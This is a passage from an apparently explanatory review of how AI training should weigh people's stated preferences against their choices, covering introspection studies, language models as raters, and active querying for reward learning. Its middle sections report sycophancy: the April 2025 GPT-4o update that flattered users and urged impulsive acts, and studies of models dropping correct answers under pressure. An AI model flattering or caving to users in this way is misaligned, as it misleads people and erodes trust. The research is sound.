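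A rule with weights based on the rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on the choices themselves. These differences are weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by relying on what users say they want, though they have attracted attention as a measure of it. The researchers gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%, a larger gap than the near tie in the rankings justifies. They also derived the choice-based weights from the same 750 choices they had available for testing. The published precision and recall imply that the rule based on rankings picked the same side of the pair about 95% of the time, while participants picked that side 55% of the time. Because the rule barely responded to the emails, its accuracy can't show much about whether people know what they want.

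In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, based on eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and 404 people gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Participants who finished all five sessions then scored each feature's influence on their choices, ranked the features, and could also describe their strategy in words. The researchers compared these reports with the importance of each feature in a model fitted to the person's choices.

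The people who chose most consistently showed the largest mismatch between their scores and their choices. They relied on only a few features but claimed that more had influenced them. People who chose less consistently used many features and reported many, so their scores matched their choices better. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the groups did not clearly differ in their rankings or written descriptions. So the consistent choosers may have exaggerated how many features they used while knowing as well as the others which mattered most.

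### Whether people know why they chose

Some participants may have named features that they thought ought to matter. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often explain their behaviour this way. They reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one study, shoppers examined four identical pairs of stockings and chose the right-most pair far more often than the left-most. None gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked.

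On this account, the shoppers consulted a theory about why people choose stockings, which included quality as a reason. Such explanations are correct when the theory is correct, but a stranger with the same theory could have given them. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, a 1981 critique, called the review selective and argued that the participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. It also objected to using the similarity between participants' and observers' explanations as evidence that participants lack access to their own thinking.

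In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices, allowing for people who take shortcuts such as looking at a single attribute. They also paid observers to study another person's choices and guess that person's weights.

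| Study | Average correlation between reported and estimated weights |
|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 |
| Films | 0.57 |

The observers saw the same choices and earned money for accuracy, but their correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So the participants must have known something about themselves that their choices didn't show. Decision scientists had expected a correlation of only 0.44 for the homes.

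The conditions favoured accurate reporting, because participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. About half of those choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Participants were worse at describing their method, and only 35% to 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used.

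The results on stockings and homes are compatible. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that participants had deliberately compared, whereas nobody would think to look for an influence from the position of the stockings. The length of a chatbot's answer falls between these two cases. PRISM can't show whether people know that they reward length, because its survey didn't include that question. The comments about shorter answers suggest that some do.

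People can also know what they want and fail to write it down. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of a person's later choices when given only their earlier choices, and 71% when given only their instructions. Two earlier choices were enough for it to predict as accurately as it did from the instructions.

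When Ellis and Huang had an AI write the instructions instead, the predictions were about as good as those based on choices. So the preferences could be put into words, but people had trouble doing so. The results also varied widely between people. Choices worked better for about half of the participants, instructions for a quarter, and the two did equally well for the rest. When participants had to pick one of the two for the AI, they picked the better one no more often than they would have by chance.

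### Other explanations for the gap

The traveller who asked for refunds and bought cheap tickets may lack self-knowledge, but there are at least four other possibilities.

The traveller may have meant something broader by "refunds", such as being able to change plans. A non-refundable ticket with free date changes might offer that, but the assistant would count choosing it as evidence against the stated preference. The PRISM results fit this explanation, since statements and ratings agreed better when the researchers measured attributes as people perceive them. The accuracy of the people choosing homes also fits, since they saw the same nine attributes in the options and in the questions. No experiment has yet isolated the cause, but Chen and colleagues propose testing this by asking people about the same property in both abstract and concrete terms before they rate anything.

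The traveller may also have had few chances to act on the preference. If refundable tickets always cost $200 more, the purchases show only that the traveller values a refund at less than $200. Similarly, PRISM participants rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average, but someone who asks four chatbots about gardening will probably get four safe answers, so their ratings of those answers can't show that they care about safety. Stated importance also varied little, averaging close to 90 for both helpfulness and factuality, which leaves few people with clearly lower ratings for comparison. A lack of variation can't explain the email results, because half of those emails were urgent and half were not.

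Measurement error makes any two quantities look less related than they are. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the statements × reliability of the estimated weights)

where reliability is 1 for a perfect measurement and 0 for pure noise. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the halves had an average correlation of only 0.02. That implies a reliability of about 0.04 for all of the conversations together. Even if everyone knew their own weights perfectly, a study that compared those weights with statements one person at a time would find a correlation of at most about 0.2. Their main analysis avoids this problem by pooling everyone's ratings. It also shows that the individual differences are real, at least for length. The average weight on length was 0.23, in units that allow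 for how widely each person spreads their ratings, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, but six conversations are too few to tell which one.

Finally, the traveller's preferences may have changed, or may depend on the trip. The kidney study repeated six comparisons within and across sessions, and on average people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when each patient had several advantages. If someone gives one answer to a comparison 80% of the time, no fixed set of weights can predict more than 80% of their answers to it. Some of these changes may be slips and others second thoughts, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which are which. In PRISM, length counted for more when people discussed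 controversial topics or wrote longer messages, so a single slider setting can't describe that preference across conversations.

These explanations can all be true at once, so a low correlation between stated preferences and choices isn't by itself evidence that people don't know what they want. It also doesn't settle whether a system should follow what people say or what they choose. The measured gap is smallest when people are asked about the same properties that vary between the options, and when each person makes enough choices to give a reliable estimate. Most surveys of AI users meet neither condition.

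### Language models as raters

Language models now supply many of the comparisons used in training, and their stated values and choices differ too. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about general principles and then gave them specific cases. The probability of following a principle differed between the two by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both models from early 2025. Some of the questions weren't equivalent, though. One asked whether people in general put looks before money when choosing a partner, while the matching case told the model to choose a partner for itself. Giving models an explicit criterion doesn't fully solve the problem. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025), Qwen3 models judging answers by such a criterion made more mistakes when it favoured the answer that most people liked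 less. Models can also rely more than people on surface features such as length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of an answer's wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

The size of the gap also depends on whether a model may decline to choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models rank 16 values, first by comparing them in the abstract and then by resolving dilemmas. The two rankings agreed much better when the models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers left those answers out. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models,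 because they made too few definite choices to support a ranking. Forcing a choice can therefore record a preference where the model has only a weak one or none, and the same could happen when human raters have to pick a winner.

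## Whether training should follow what people say or what they choose

The traveller says that refunds matter more than price, but gives them up to save a little over $50. A reward model can learn a high weight on refunds from the statement or a low one from the purchases. Better measurement might shrink the disagreement. If some of it remains, the developer has to decide whether the assistant should serve the stated preference or the one implied by the purchases, and that is partly a moral question.

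### The case for choices

The argument for fitting a reward model to choices runs roughly as follows.

1. Choices involve real trade-offs.
2. Statements are cheap and often aspirational.
3. A system should serve the wants that people act on, so its reward model should fit their choices.

The traveller who takes the cheaper ticket gives up the refund, whereas someone filling in a survey can rate everything as very important. But most of the choices used to train chatbots have little consequence for the person choosing. A contractor doesn't have to live with the answer they pick, and a user gives up nothing by clicking thumbs-up. Defenders of choices can reply that even a comparison without stakes makes people give up one answer for another. There is also some evidence that judgements without stakes match what people would pay for. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM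 participants back to rate four chatbots and say how much they would pay for each. The highest rating and the highest bid went to the same chatbot 72.3% of the time. Nobody actually paid, though, so the bids had no real stakes either.

People who say what they want sometimes describe what they would like to want. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more than any other value they expected from AI. In the paper's own experiment, people were less satisfied with a chatbot instructed to put accuracy before agreement. But an aspiration may be exactly what a person wants help with. A smoker who says they want to quit can mean it and still buy cigarettes. Statements can also be stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed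 that the text still reflected their preferences. Even so, a stable statement can be vague about trade-offs. The traveller may sincerely want refunds for years without ever working out what they are worth.

The last step in the argument depends on the moral view that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, so a developer who overrules their choices may just be imposing its own taste. This is persuasive for flights, since nobody asked the developer to steer travellers away from cheap tickets, but less so when the choices come from hired raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters' judgements: extending the designers' own judgements, providing evidence about some fact, or carrying authority because the raters represent the public. Only the third gives a developer a reason to defer to the choices themselves, and a few dozen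 contractors following a company's instructions don't obviously represent anyone. If the choices are instead evidence about which answer is more helpful, the developer should discount them wherever they are likely to mislead.

### The case for statements

The opposing argument also has three steps.

1. Choices reflect impulse, flattery and presentation as well as what people want.
2. Considered statements express what people endorse.
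3. A system should serve what people endorse, so training should follow their statements.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how users' impulsive choices can mislead even a well-meaning developer. It compares an online platform to the host of a party. A guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away.

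Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, who go through a stream of posts or videos together.

- While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it but still cost W.
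- After each item, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next with probability p, whether or not the reflective self would rather leave.

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p) more. So

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the average benefit would be negative, the reflective self stays away from the platform. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results.

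| Content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish content that doubles the user's benefit from content that wipes it out, because both produce sessions of ten items. If its developers keep making the content harder to stop watching, sessions grow longer until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues get this result even though they assume that the platform's only aim is to benefit the user. Some content becomes more valuable as it becomes harder to put down, and the benefit can then rise for a while before it falls, so they don't claim that engagement is always misleading.

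The model assumes that people's real preferences are the ones they hold on reflection. It explains what goes wrong if impulse and reflection conflict, but it can't show that reflection should take priority. The model fits someone who regrets every evening of watching videos well, but someone who says they ought to be reading serious books instead may just be expressing guilt rather than a real preference.

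### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI had a similar problem with ratings in April 2025. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

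OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

To see how this could happen, suppose a frank answer scores 2 on the main signal and 0 on expected thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 1 and 1.5. If thumbs count half as much as the main signal, the frank answer wins by 2 to 1.75. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 2.5 to 2. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI didn't give the real weights.)

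Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

This case only partly supports following statements over choices, because the warnings came from staff who knew OpenAI's Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, rather than from users who had been asked what they wanted. It is good evidence for checking choices against a written standard, but it doesn't show that users should write that standard. It is also weak evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't report results without the new signal.

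OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release even when user metrics look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

### Whether people prefer sycophantic answers

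Later experiments suggest that the users who liked the update were not unusual. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers. They also trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more, depending on the study and the kind of trust.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One was sycophantic, one was neutral, and one challenged the user's views. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic version, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Those who did were more likely than those who picked another version to say that their choice understood them best, but no more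 likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Arguably, these people made no mistake, since feeling understood is worth something and they may have wanted company more than advice. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for hidden harms in a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, some of whom had no chatbot. Those with a sycophantic chatbot consistently found it more helpful and understanding than others found a neutral one. But they ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. This difference is small, the measure was exploratory, and the researchers had chosen topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Still, a developer who looked only at ratings of the chatbot would have missed the lower satisfaction.

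Naveed and Fain compared four versions of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. They measured each version's accuracy on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people discussed topics such as the four-day working week with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
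|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants did not favor the extra-sycophantic version over the default, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time without being told to. That may be as much agreement as people want. The results don't show that people prefer falsehoods, because participants never saw the factual questions. They may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement, and Naveed and Fain can't separate the two. The difference matters because a developer could make a model warmer without making it less honest.

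### What Twitter users said they wanted

Even if choices are this easy to sway, the case for following what people say depends on whether they endorse something better when they stop to think. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter, whose algorithm favoured tweets that a user was likely to reply to, share or linger on. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

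Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly more than the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those tweets were much angrier than the chronological ones. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted from political content.

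Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by the user's own answers. The new top ten contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's, but the drop in partisan content came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, which suggests that what people endorse can be as one-sided as what they click on.

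The small pool of tweets may have exaggerated this problem. The algorithm picked about half of them for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. Breaking ties in favor of the less hostile tweet greatly reduced hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side. But that rule reflects the researchers' view of good content rather than anything the users said.

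### Following neither

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose assistant shouldn't treat even a sincere, well-considered statement of what someone wants as its final target. People revise their preferences as they learn, and adapt them to what is available, even in oppressive or addictive surroundings. An assistant that aims to satisfy preferences therefore has no good way to choose when those preferences change, or when two options are too different to rank.

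Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI assistant should follow standards for being a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. Such an assistant admits that it may not know what the user wants. It helps with a hard choice without pretending that one option is best, can put the user's values ahead of an immediate request, and may refuse to harm others. They argue that training already works partly this way, since a rater who decides which answer is more truthful is applying a standard, even if the developer calls the result a preference.

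They accept ordinary reward learning for narrow tasks, such as travel planning, in which people are willing to trade one value against another. So the flight assistant can reasonably learn a weight on refunds. A system that also advised the traveller on whether to change careers would need more than ordinary reward learning.

The proposal still leaves the original dispute unresolved, because to find out what people expect of a good assistant, a developer has to ask them or observe what they reward. But it does make the target explicit, which researchers often fail to do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

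*The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025) defends the usual practice. In political philosophy, ideal theory describes a perfectly just society, while non-ideal theory looks for improvements to the present one. Pattison places RLHF in the non-ideal tradition, since developers compare outputs, reduce the harms they find and repeat, without first agreeing on a full account of the good. In an abstract of what seems to be the same argument, Pattison adds that we may not need to know the ideal to recognise an improvement, and that moving towards the ideal can make things worse when part of it is out of reach.

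The GPT-4o episode can support either side of this argument. OpenAI noticed a harm and reversed it within days, as one would hope from Pattison's account. But users' reactions before release had favored the harmful version. Repeated comparisons also correct only the faults that somebody can see, and slow harms like those in the three-week trial are much harder to notice.

Training can also change the preferences it is meant to follow. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that developers should therefore govern how a system influences what people come to want, and ask whether people would endorse the change on reflection. In the three-week trial, people who used a sycophantic chatbot became more inclined than those who used a neutral one to take personal problems to the chatbot rather than to friends and family. A developer who later trained on their choices or statements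 would be using data that the chatbot had already influenced.

### Personalised training in PRISM-X

Training on each person's own preferences might avoid flattery. PRISM-X tested this with the same people whose ratings from 2023 were the training data. In each of four conversations, participants compared four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was a small Llama model, and two were fine-tuned versions of it. One of these versions learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned an adjustment for each person. The fourth chatbot had no extra training but received a written description of the user.

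| Chatbot | Share of first choices | Rating out of 100, compared with the original | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, adjusted to the person | 31.8% | +5.78 | 355 characters |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 | 355 characters |
| Original | 22.0% | – | 306 characters |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.61 | 262 characters |

Most of the gain came from training on everyone's ratings, and the personal adjustment added only about 1.5 points. Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, by 0.50 on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to present themselves as a friend, by 0.63. Participants rated answers with either trait higher, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length. Participants favored specific, concrete answers even more, so flattery wasn't the main thing they liked.

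The models trained on ratings did better than those given descriptions, but this may not mean that ratings reveal more about people. Half of the descriptions contained only demographic details such as age and employment, and the others mixed the person's statements with a summary of their earlier ratings. The answers based on descriptions were also shorter, which accounted for much of their poor performance. And the experiment measured success by immediate ratings, the same kind of signal used to train the models that did better, so a model that served people better over several months but pleased them less at first would have scored worse.

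Participants found stated preferences and ratings of outputs the two most acceptable methods, and didn't seem to see them as competing. They found it more acceptable for a system to learn from preferences they had expressed deliberately (74.2 out of 100) than from passive sources such as demographics or chat history (52.5).

### Compromises

A developer could ask for ratings later, once people have lived with the results. OpenAI plans to weight long-term satisfaction, though it didn't say how it would measure it. Delay alone may not be enough. In the three-week trial, people continued to prefer the sycophantic chatbot through 12 sessions, and the downside appeared only when researchers asked about their relationships with other people. Later judgements also depend on luck. A traveller who never had to cancel may conclude that a refundable ticket was a waste of money, even if it was a sensible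 precaution.

Another option is to have people think before they rate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions that people make after longer deliberation. A simple version would add a weight k to the usual loss:

loss = −(average over all pairs of k × log P(chosen over rejected))

The developer would set k higher for raters who had checked an answer's claims, or for a traveller who had seen what a cancellation would cost. Having people check this information first makes each comparison slower and more expensive. It also gives influence to whoever decides what people should consider.

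Developers can also combine choices with statements. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses passive engagement only to the extent that it matches and predicts what users say they want. Another method measures whether people return to a platform, on the theory that returning is more deliberate than watching one more video.

Averaging what people say with what they choose can go wrong. Suppose the traveller's purchases imply a refund weight of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.3, while the statement suggests a weight of 2, with a standard error of 1. The standard method weights each estimate by one over its squared error, which gives a combined weight of about 0.62. With four times as many purchases, the error on the first estimate halves and the combined weight falls to about 0.53. As purchases accumulate, the statement has less and less effect on the result, which is reasonable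 if the purchases are merely noisy, but not if the traveller overlooks the refund terms every time.

A statement is more useful here as a reason to look for a mistake. The assistant could show the refund terms prominently for a few bookings. If the traveller starts paying for refundable tickets, the earlier purchases probably reflected the page layout. If the traveller keeps buying the cheap tickets, the statement may have been aspirational or meant something other than refunds.

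## Queries aimed at neglected features and unstated constraints

An assistant that displays the refund terms more prominently has already guessed that refunds are the problem. Usually it could be wrong about dozens of features, and the user will tolerate only a few questions. The assistant therefore needs a way to identify where its knowledge is weakest and which question would help most.

### How much a question can reveal

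The usual measure is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the principal's objectives from asking a question. Uncertainty here means entropy, which for a set of possibilities with probabilities p is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The unit is the bit. An unknown that is equally likely to be one of two things has an entropy of 1 bit, and something already known has an entropy of 0. Then

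information gain = H before asking − average H after the answer

where the average covers all the answers the user might give, weighted by how likely each one is.

The flight assistant has the user's weight for price, which is 1 per $100 saved, but no information about the weight for refunds. Suppose the refund weight is either 0 or 3 with equal probability, so the assistant starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If it offers two refundable tickets, the refund weight cancels out of the comparison, so the uncertainty is still 1 bit after the user chooses and the information gain is 0.

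If the assistant instead offers a choice between a refundable ticket and a non-refundable one that is $150 cheaper, the cheaper ticket's reward is higher by 1.5 minus the refund weight. A user who doesn't care about refunds (a weight of 0) takes the cheaper ticket 82% of the time, and a user with a weight of 3 takes it 18% of the time. If the user takes the cheaper ticket, the probability that the weight is 0 rises from 50% to 82%. If the user takes the refundable one, the probability that the weight is 3 rises by the same amount. In both cases the entropy falls to 0.69 bits, so the assistant gains about 0.31 bits.

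The assistant could also ask directly whether refunds matter. If people answer that question correctly 90% of the time, the assistant ends up 90% sure, and its uncertainty falls by 0.53 bits to 0.47 bits.

| Question | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| Two refundable tickets, one of them cheaper | 0 |
| Non-refundable ticket $600 cheaper than a refundable one | 0.02 |
| Two tickets at the same price, only one refundable | 0.21 |
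| Non-refundable ticket $150 cheaper than a refundable one | 0.31 |
| "Do refunds matter to you?", answered correctly 90% of the time | 0.53 |

A saving of $600 reveals almost nothing because nearly everyone takes it, whatever they think of refunds.

The direct question's advantage depends on the assumed 90% accuracy. If people answered it correctly 82% of the time, it would be no better than the $150 comparison. Two of those comparisons yield about 0.51 bits if the user's errors are independent, which nearly matches the direct question. Asking the direct question twice would probably get the same answer twice. The example also makes the direct question look better than it is by allowing only two possible weights, since in reality a "yes" leaves open how much a refund is worth.

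Some questions also take more work to answer than others. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let a robot choose between several kinds of feedback, including approval of its actions, corrections, rankings and demonstrations. The robot considers how informative each kind has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond. In four simulated tasks, this method avoided side effects, such as broken vases, at least as well as the alternatives. Corrections alone also worked with few queries, but they require someone to watch the robot the whole time. All the feedback came from simulated people who never made mistakes.

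### When the system is confident and wrong

Information gain is calculated from what the system already believes, so it can mislead when those beliefs are false. A user might care about refunds but have spent a year buying tickets without reading the small print. Their purchases would be a random mix of refundable and non-refundable tickets, which looks just like indifference to refunds. If the assistant becomes 95% sure that the refund weight is 0, it will correctly calculate from that belief that the $150 comparison has an expected gain of only 0.06 bits, and it will ask about something else.

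Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied the same problem in robots that learn from demonstrations. In their example, a person guides a robot arm that is carrying a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the arm passes a nearby laptop at all sorts of distances. The model of the person includes a separate level of attention for each feature:

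P(path) ∝ exp(Σ attention × weight × feature value)

If attention to the laptop is zero, the weight on the laptop doesn't affect the probability of any path. The demonstrations then can't show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or does care but was busy with the cup. Merker and colleagues call the laptop's distance underspecified, meaning that it matters to the person but the data so far provide little information about it.

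One solution is for the robot to name the neglected feature and ask for more demonstrations. In a test with twelve people and a real robot arm, the learned reward improved slightly when the robot named the feature, and got slightly worse when it gave no guidance or only showed its current behaviour. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the robot assuming that people had concentrated on the feature it named, and so giving that feature more weight in learning. Without this adjustment, the guided demonstrations were no better than the others.

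Asking for more demonstrations also relies on someone who already had trouble demonstrating the feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a later four-step method in which the robot asks for preference comparisons instead.

1. The robot sorts the features into well taught, underspecified and irrelevant. People keep a feature fairly constant across demonstrations if they are attending to it, so a large variance suggests neglect. To find out what counts as large, the researchers simulated demonstrators who attended to each feature or ignored it. The robot picks the set of neglected features that best explains the variances it sees. To find the irrelevant ones, it asks a language model, GPT-5.2, ten times whether each feature matters for the task, and goes with the majority.
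2. It reshapes its prior, the belief about the weights that it holds before asking anything. This belief is roughly a bell curve for each weight. The robot keeps the curves for well-taught features. For underspecified features it throws away what it thought it had learned and starts with a flat curve. For irrelevant ones it uses a curve centred on zero, which is narrower if the language model was more consistent.
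3. It shows the person the two paths with the highest information gain. Because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the underspecified features, these paths tend to differ in exactly those features.
4. It tells the person what to attend to, for example by saying that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asking them to focus on that. It then treats the answer as if nothing else had influenced it.

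In the flight example, the second step would lower the assistant's confidence from 95% back to 50%, and the expected information gain from the $150 comparison would rise from 0.06 bits to 0.31.

In the two simulated scenes, a robot carried either coffee past a laptop and a person or a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. Each scene had four features that mattered and four that didn't, and the simulated demonstrators neglected one or two of the four that mattered. The researchers used the true reward to score the paths the robot ranked highest. Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the new method beat standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The headline figure of 30.8% is the largest gap for any one combination, and it occurred in the stove scene after four questions.

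A version that only suppressed the irrelevant features did better than the standard method but worse than the full one. Much of the improvement therefore came from discarding what the robot had wrongly learned about the neglected features. But if the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discards good information and has to ask more questions to recover it.

Merker and colleagues also tested a real robot arm in a kitchen with a knife, a stove and a stand-in for a cat. In one test, distance to the cat was the feature neglected in the demonstrations. After ten questions, the arm still carried the knife much closer to the cat with the standard method than with the new one.

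### What people gained and lost from being told where to look

In a second study, 12 people answered ten comparisons for each of two coffee-carrying tasks under four conditions, with or without the reshaped prior and with or without the instruction to focus on one feature. Both changes improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest. The instruction also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to about 17 out of 100, but participants didn't clearly prefer having it.

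The study tests only the method's questions. A simulated demonstrator supplied the flawed demonstrations, and the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so it never had to identify them itself. They also told participants all four objectives in advance, including staying away from the laptop, so participants were passing on objectives that someone else had written down. The method has not yet been tested on objectives that a person holds but has never put into words.

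In the simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, telling people to focus on a single feature improved the learned reward at first but then made it worse. The answers showed that the laptop mattered, but not how much it mattered compared with keeping the cup upright. Because the method limits the overall size of the weights, the other weights shrank as the laptop's weight grew, even though no answer had indicated that those features mattered less.

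The flight assistant would soon have this problem, because a user told to consider only refund terms will choose the refundable ticket whether a refund is worth $50 or $500 to them. One participant in the robot study wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features without help. A sensible compromise would be to start with focused questions and then let people weigh all the features together, but Merker and colleagues leave open when to switch.

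The focused questions still helped the real participants, even after ten comparisons, probably because they, unlike the simulated person, don't attend to every feature equally well when given no instruction.

### Limiting the worst case

Maximising information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights as equally worth removing. Some of it makes no difference to what the system should do, and some could be very expensive. An alternative is to ask questions that limit how badly things could turn out. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, do this with minimax regret, which they define in three stages:

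regret of a plan under one reward = value of the best plan under that reward − value of this plan

maximum regret of a plan = its largest regret under any reward that is still possible

minimax regret = the smallest maximum regret that any plan achieves

Here is the calculation for a non-refundable ticket that is $100 cheaper than a refundable one, when the refund weight could be anything from 0 to 3.

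| Ticket | Regret if the weight is 0 | Regret if the weight is 3 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable, $100 cheaper | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Refundable | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The assistant should book the refundable ticket, which can leave the user at most the equivalent of $100 worse off than the non-refundable one. Before booking, it could ask whether a refund is worth at least $150 to the user. If the user says yes, the refundable ticket is certainly better, and the assistant doesn't need to ask whether the exact weight is 1.5 or 3. If the user says no, the non-refundable ticket becomes the safer choice, with a maximum regret of 0.5, or $50.

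When refundability is a constraint, its weight has no upper limit, so the maximum regret of the cheap ticket is infinite. The assistant would then refuse to book the ticket until it had asked.

Regan and Boutilier apply the idea to tasks with many steps, where every action in every situation has its own unknown reward. The system starts with an upper and a lower bound on each reward. It calculates the plan with the smallest maximum regret, along with the rewards and rival plan that would make that plan look worst. It then picks a reward that has a wide gap between its bounds and matters a lot to one of the two plans. The user says whether that reward is above the midpoint of its bounds, and either answer halves the gap. The system repeats this until the maximum regret is small enough. At any point, if the true rewards lie within the bounds, no other plan can beat the system's plan by more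 than the current maximum regret.

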